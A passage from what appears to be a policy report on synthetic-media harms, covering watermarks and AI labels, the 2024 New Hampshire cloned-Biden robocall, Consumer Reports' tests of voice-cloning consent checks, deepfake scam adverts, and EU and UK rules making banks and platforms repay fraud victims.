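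Attackers can remove a mark from synthetic media, but they could also add a false one to a genuine photograph, so that a platform labels real evidence as synthetic. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore ask providers to test whether attackers can copy or alter marks as well as delete them. Signed metadata is hard to forge, because an attacker would need the company's secret key, but it has no protection against deletion. A watermark is harder to delete, but an attacker may be able to copy it onto another picture. So it makes sense to use both, though the origin of a picture with neither remains unknown.

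A weak mark can still be useful. Most people who share a striking picture don't want to deceive anyone and won't alter the file. If the platform labels the picture the first time, many of them may not share it, or will at least share it with the label attached.

### What labels do to viewers' beliefs

The Washington Post cites research by Dilrukshi Gamage and Arosha Bandara, who found that labelling content as AI-generated was an effective way to let viewers know it was fake. However, in experiments that Clark and Lewandowsky describe in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), participants watched a deepfake of somebody confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. A specific warning reduced the video's influence, but many participants still relied on the video to judge the person's guilt, even when they believed the warning.

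The wording of a label also matters. "AI-generated" describes how a picture was made, but viewers may take it as a judgement on whether the content is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK. The label made headlines seem less accurate even when they were true or written by a human, though the effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. The size of the effect may differ for pictures, but the result suggests that labels could harm honest users, such as a charity that illustrates a true story with an AI-generated image.

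Patchy labelling may also make unlabelled pictures more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines had warnings, people were more inclined to believe the false headlines that had none. Suppose a feed contains 100 real pictures and 100 synthetic ones, and the platform labels 12 of the synthetic ones, in line with the 2025 rate. Of the 188 pictures without a label, 88 are synthetic. A viewer who assumed that unlabelled pictures were real would be wrong about 47% of them, compared with 50% if the platform labelled nothing.

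### What labels do for each harm

Labels are most useful against political deception, because the harm depends on viewers believing the picture. A voter who learns that a candidate never gave a speech can discount it, at least in part. Labels also have a considerable advantage over removal, because they let a platform keep satire online without misleading people who miss the joke. But the label has to appear with the picture from the start. If it is added two days later, or appears only in a description that few people open, most viewers will already have formed an opinion.

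A label does very little about a fake nude, which does harm even when every viewer knows it is fake. It could help the girl in the picture convince a teacher or an employer that she never posed for it, but the picture would stay in circulation. A nudify site could watermark every picture, comply fully with Article 50(2), and still break the EU's ban on making the pictures. Platforms should therefore never treat a label as an alternative to removing NCII. The same is true of CSAM, which is illegal with or without a label.

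The hidden mark can help these victims more than the visible label can. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to record the name of the AI system and the company, and optionally the model and its version. That could help victims who can't prove which model a nudify app used. If the developer of a closed model added a watermark before the picture left its servers, the mark could identify the developer even when the picture came from somebody else's app. The topless images made with the Tokyo developer's app could then have been traced to Grok without the notice that the app happened to display. The victim would have had evidence for a lawsuit, and xAI would have known which customer's app to examine.

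A content platform could use the same mark before anyone complains. A watermark can't show consent, but if a realistic picture contains nudity and carries a generator's mark, the platform could reasonably hold it back until the uploader shows that the person in it agreed or doesn't exist. This check would miss pictures from unmarked open-weight models and delay some makers of lawful erotic images. But stopping even some pictures before publication helps victims far more than putting an AI label on a picture that a victim's whole school has seen.

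## Cloned voices and deepfake scam adverts

Fraudsters copy the voice of a grandchild or a company director, and they make famous people appear to recommend investments. A label can weaken a deepfake that works by deceiving people, but nobody sees a label during a phone call. Fraud and political deception are therefore a good test of whether the lessons from sexual imagery apply to other deepfakes.

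Scam losses are large but hard to attribute to AI. People in the US reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, according to official figures cited in the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), but many impostors use no AI. The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) gives an FBI figure of $893 million for that year, but this covers all AI-related scams, not just those using cloned voices. Victims can't always tell whether a voice was cloned, since a frightened grandparent may also believe a human mimic.

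### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received 9,581 calls in which a voice like President Biden's told them not to vote and to "save" their vote for November. The political consultant Steve Kramer had written the script, hired an acquaintance to clone the voice, and chosen the number that appeared on people's phones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The number belonged to a local political operative who had nothing to do with the calls. The operation took 36 hours, according to the League of Women Voters, which later sued.

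The acquaintance, a magician, made the clone with a commercial service from ElevenLabs, according to *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to the US Senate on behalf of the non-profit product tester Consumer Reports. ElevenLabs could have recognised the sitting president's voice and asked whether he had agreed, even though it could not have known about the phone calls and the script alone was only strange political advice. By March 2025 the company's listed safeguards included No-Go Voices, a feature that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures (Biometric Update).

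The phone carrier, Lingo Telecom, had a different clue. American phone companies sign calls to show how far the recipient's carrier can trust the caller's number. The highest level, A, means the signing company knows its customer and has verified that the customer may use the number. Level B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified their right to use the number, and level C means it can confirm neither.

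Lingo gave 3,978 of the calls level A. According to *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), its settlement with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, Lingo relied on its customer's word. The customer, Life Corporation, transmitted calls for others and had certified that it would identify its own customers and that it had verified their numbers. Lingo had also researched Life Corporation and had carried its calls for 16 years, apparently without seeing a reason to doubt it. But Lingo did not itself check whether Life Corporation's customer was allowed to use this number.

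The FCC had proposed a $2 million penalty and settled for $1 million. Lingo also agreed to give level A only to numbers it had assigned itself, to collect documents proving the identity of certain customers, and to refuse payment in cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency. Correctly giving the calls level B would not necessarily have stopped them, since carriers still connect level B calls, but it would have removed a false assurance. These checks don't require detecting AI, so they work equally well against a human impressionist.

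The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. New Hampshire had also charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025, although he admitted creating the calls (New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025)). In the League's civil case, a federal court awarded damages to three voters and banned Kramer from similar campaigns. The court ruled by default because Kramer never appeared, so the judgment is weak evidence of how a contested case would have gone. Lingo, Life Corporation and a third company settled.

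### Six voice-cloning products

Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products in March 2025. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio, as a stranger could. Brookman describes what each company required, and NBC Miami reports how well the two stricter checks worked.

| Product | Consent check | Result | Details needed for an account |
|---|---|---|---|
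| Descript | Recording of a specific consent statement | Somewhat effective | Name, email or both |
| Resemble AI | Recording made in real time | Testers easily got round it | More than name and email |
| ElevenLabs | Tick a box | Testers made a clone | More than name and email |
| Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT | Tick a box | Testers made a clone | Name, email or both |

Descript's check is better because it asks for a consent statement that the speaker has probably never said in public, so a video from social media is unlikely to contain it. A live recording doesn't give the same assurance unless the company also verifies who is speaking and what they say. But a clone from another service could supply Descript's statement, as NBC Miami notes, so a single careless company weakens the checks at all the others.

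Descript had the best consent check but asked for almost nothing that would identify a customer. No product in the test was strong at both checking consent and identifying customers. The test used one voice, so it shows which safeguards existed but not how often people misused each product.

Two of the six have changed considerably. PlayHT no longer exists. Meta bought it in July 2025 and shut its service for developers that December, according to *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*, a page by PlayHT's competitor ElevenLabs. Speechify now has the user read out a script, but when the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, retested it with law students in 2026, they found that it did not check whether the recording matched the script. They cloned Biden's voice from one of his speeches and had the clone deliver the New Hampshire message again.

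That finding comes from a draft complaint asking the authorities to act against Speechify, so the complainants had a reason to emphasise failures. But the test was simple, and the company could easily disprove a false result. An unchecked script may be worse than a tick box in one respect, because it gives honest users and regulators the impression that somebody has verified consent.

In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED to ask whether they require a unique script, how many people have tried to clone blocked voices, and what share of those attempts they stop in time (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). That share would be the voice equivalent of the stop rate at the start of this report. No company seems to have published its answers.

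### What each safeguard misses

A consent check protects people whose voices a fraudster wants to copy, including private individuals. But many scams don't need a particular person's voice. A fraudster posing as a bank or tax office employee can use any confident voice, and the services offer thousands of ready-made ones. Romance fraudsters can do the same, because the victim has never met the person they are pretending to be.

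A list of blocked voices has a narrower use. The company compares each new sample with stored recordings of the people on its list and refuses to clone the voice if they match. This suits presidents and film stars, whose voices are easy to obtain and valuable to fraudsters. It doesn't stop someone from cloning the voice of a grandson or a little-known executive. In 2019 the managing director of a British energy company wired more than $240,000 abroad because a caller using a clone of his boss's voice told him to. Adding every private person to such a list would require collecting everyone's voice first.

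Consumer Reports recommends that voice-cloning companies collect card details as well as names and emails, so that investigators can trace a recording to a customer. A watermark in the audio could make that connection if it survives transmission over the phone. Tracing would probably deter a consultant with a business to lose, but it would be much less of a deterrent to a foreign gang with stolen cards. Charging for the service is an even weaker deterrent, since Speechify's cheapest plan with cloning costs $19 a month and one New Hampshire resident paid callers $5,000.

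All of these measures depend on the fraudster using a company's service. Anyone can run an open voice model on their own computer, where no company can ask for consent or keep an account record. The security firm NCC Group, which Hassan's letters quote, found in 2025 that even people with limited skills and money could get what they needed for real-time cloning. Real-time cloning changes the fraudster's voice as they speak during the call, so a company has no script to check in advance.

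This is the same displacement problem as with nudify apps, but a fraud gang is less likely than an impulsive teenager to give up when a tool blocks a request. The gang works for money, can hire someone with technical skill, and can spread the cost of setting up an open model over thousands of calls. Safeguards at commercial services still have some value against people like Kramer, who needed a convincing voice quickly and relied on someone else to make it.

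### Why adverts are easier to check than posts

Deepfake adverts reach victims through companies that could examine the adverts before showing them. Brookman describes fake videos on Meta's platforms in which Trump and Biden offered cash to people who filled in a form, and fake celebrities promoting Medicare scams on YouTube. One person reportedly lost $690,000 after seeing a deepfake of Elon Musk endorse an investment.

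A platform has much more evidence about the purpose of a video in an advert than about the same video in an ordinary post. With an ordinary post, it sees the file, the account and perhaps a short description. An advertiser also has to provide a means of payment, choose an audience and usually supply a link. The platform can compare all of these with earlier scams and notice, for example, that a new account is paying to show a famous investor to pensioners, with a link to a site registered last week.

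A platform also has more time to check adverts. It normally reviews them before they run, and a business loses little by waiting a day, compared with someone posting news of an earthquake. Since the platform earns money from each advert, it is reasonable to expect it to spend some of that money on checks. But a company may still fail to act on a problem it can see. Meta, for example, ran thousands of nudify adverts for sites and publishers that Indicator had already reported to it.

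The evidence on volume is weaker than the examples suggest. Binar, a vendor that writes about payment rules, cites a report by the bank Revolut that about 75% of frauds in which customers send the money themselves begin on social platforms. That figure includes private messages and fake sales as well as adverts, and Revolut has an interest in blaming the platforms. PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026) reports that the European Commission accused Meta in early December 2026 of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts. The accusation suggests that the problem is serious but does not show how large it is.

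Advertiser verification requires people who pay for adverts to prove who they are. It mainly raises the cost of replacing a banned account. Suppose a scam account earns $500 before the platform closes it. If a new account costs $5, the fraudster makes a large profit, but if verification raises the cost to $600, the fraudster loses money. Fraudsters can respond by hijacking verified accounts, or by buying adverts through an agency, as the nudify advertisers who used Meta's partner GatherOne did. The platform therefore has to verify the agency's clients too.

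Face matching compares the faces in an advert with reference pictures of public figures. A match isn't proof of fraud, because real endorsements and news adverts show the same faces. Suppose software finds 10,000 adverts with famous faces and 1,000 are scams. Deleting them all would remove 9,000 adverts that aren't scams, but the platform could hold them and ask each advertiser for proof of permission, or check the links first. Face matching would miss scams that use an invented doctor or a public figure whose picture the platform doesn't have. The main objection to using facial recognition against fake nudes was that it meant scanning everybody's personal photos. Scanning adverts is less intrusive.

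Both measures are easy to evaluate if platforms publish the right numbers. For verification, platforms would need to report the scam rates among verified and unverified advertisers. For face matching, they would need to report how many scams the software found before anyone saw them and how many honest adverts it delayed. The number of adverts removed is less informative because it can rise when checks improve or when fraudsters place more adverts.

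### Making platforms repay banks

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation will soon give platforms a financial reason to remove scams. A platform that fails to remove fraudulent content after being told about it will have to repay any bank that has refunded a defrauded customer, according to the law firm Linklaters.

This is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The rules will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. If they are published in January 2027, they will start to apply between July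 and October 2028.

Like the hosting exemption, the trigger depends on what the platform knows. Suppose an advert impersonates a bank and 100 people each lose €2,000. Sixty pay before anyone reports the advert, and the platform then leaves it up while another 40 pay. If the banks refund everybody, the platform could owe them €80,000 for the last 40 customers, but the banks would bear the €120,000 lost by the first 60. If the platform removes the advert promptly after the report, it owes nothing. The rule therefore rewards quick removal more than checking adverts in advance, and a fraudster can start again with a new advert that nobody has reported.

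A second rule does require a check in advance. According to Finextra, a financial news site, the largest platforms and search engines may run adverts for financial services in a member state only for companies authorised there. A platform can look up the company in an official register, which is much simpler than judging whether a video is fake. But the rule doesn't cover a deepfake of Taylor Swift selling cookware. A fraudster may also claim to be an authorised company, so the platform must verify that the advertiser represents it.

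The repayment rule also applies only if the bank has first refunded the customer. EU banks will have to do so when a fraudster impersonated the bank and the customer promptly told both the bank and the police. Banks will also be liable if they failed to take proper precautions, such as checking that the recipient's name matches the account number (European Parliament's *Payment services deal*), but victims in other cases may get nothing.

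UK banks must generally refund customers tricked into making domestic transfers, whoever the fraudster pretended to be. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Binar puts the UK cap at £85,000 per case, while the EU rule has no upper limit.

| Scam | EU refund under the new rules | UK refund |
|---|---|---|
| Caller pretends to be the customer's bank | Yes, if the customer reports it promptly | Usually, up to the cap |
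| Caller uses a grandchild's cloned voice | Only if the bank failed in its own duties | Usually, up to the cap |
| Deepfake celebrity recommends a fake investment | Only if the bank failed in its own duties | Usually, up to the cap |
| Who shares the cost | Possibly a platform that ignored a report | The bank that received the money |

The British rule covers more deepfake victims and gives the receiving bank a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers, but a platform that profits from the advert pays none of the refund. The European rule can make the platform pay, but may not in the typical case of a fake celebrity investment, because the victim's bank often won't have to refund anything. Combining the rules would cover more victims and more of the companies involved, though banks might respond by delaying or refusing many more legitimate payments.

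### When the words look harmless

A company that runs an image generator can judge whether a realistic nude of a recognisable person is misuse mostly from the image itself. The main thing the image doesn't show is whether the person consented, and a company that doesn't want to investigate that can refuse all nudity and still offer nearly everything else.

A voice company has no equivalent category of content that it could stop producing. Fraudulent speech consists of requests for help, warnings about accounts, declarations of love and payment instructions, which are also common in novels, films and real customer service. Banks need convincing examples of scams to train their staff. Consumer Reports recommends software that blocks phrases common in scams. This would stop some careless fraudsters, but others can start a fraud with a bland message such as "It's me, please call me back on this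 number", which no sensible filter would block.

The difference may also affect who is liable. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Section 230 doesn't protect Speechify, because the company creates the audio instead of just hosting it. That is a good argument about the voice, but the user of a voice service writes the false story, whereas Grok generated the nudity that made its pictures harmful. A court might therefore treat the company as the creator of the imitation but not of the story, and the outcome could depend on which of the two a victim sues over.

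A company can still look for suspicious behaviour across an account. Cloning 40 strangers' voices in a day is suspicious even if every sentence is innocent, because an audiobook narrator would have little reason to do it. But the company doesn't know whom the fraudster calls or where the money goes, and those facts turn an ordinary sentence into fraud. Brookman quotes a grandparent in New York who went to the bank for $5,000 after a call in a grandson's voice. The teller, who presumably had not heard the call, said it was a scam, but the grandparent didn't believe her because the voice was so convincing.
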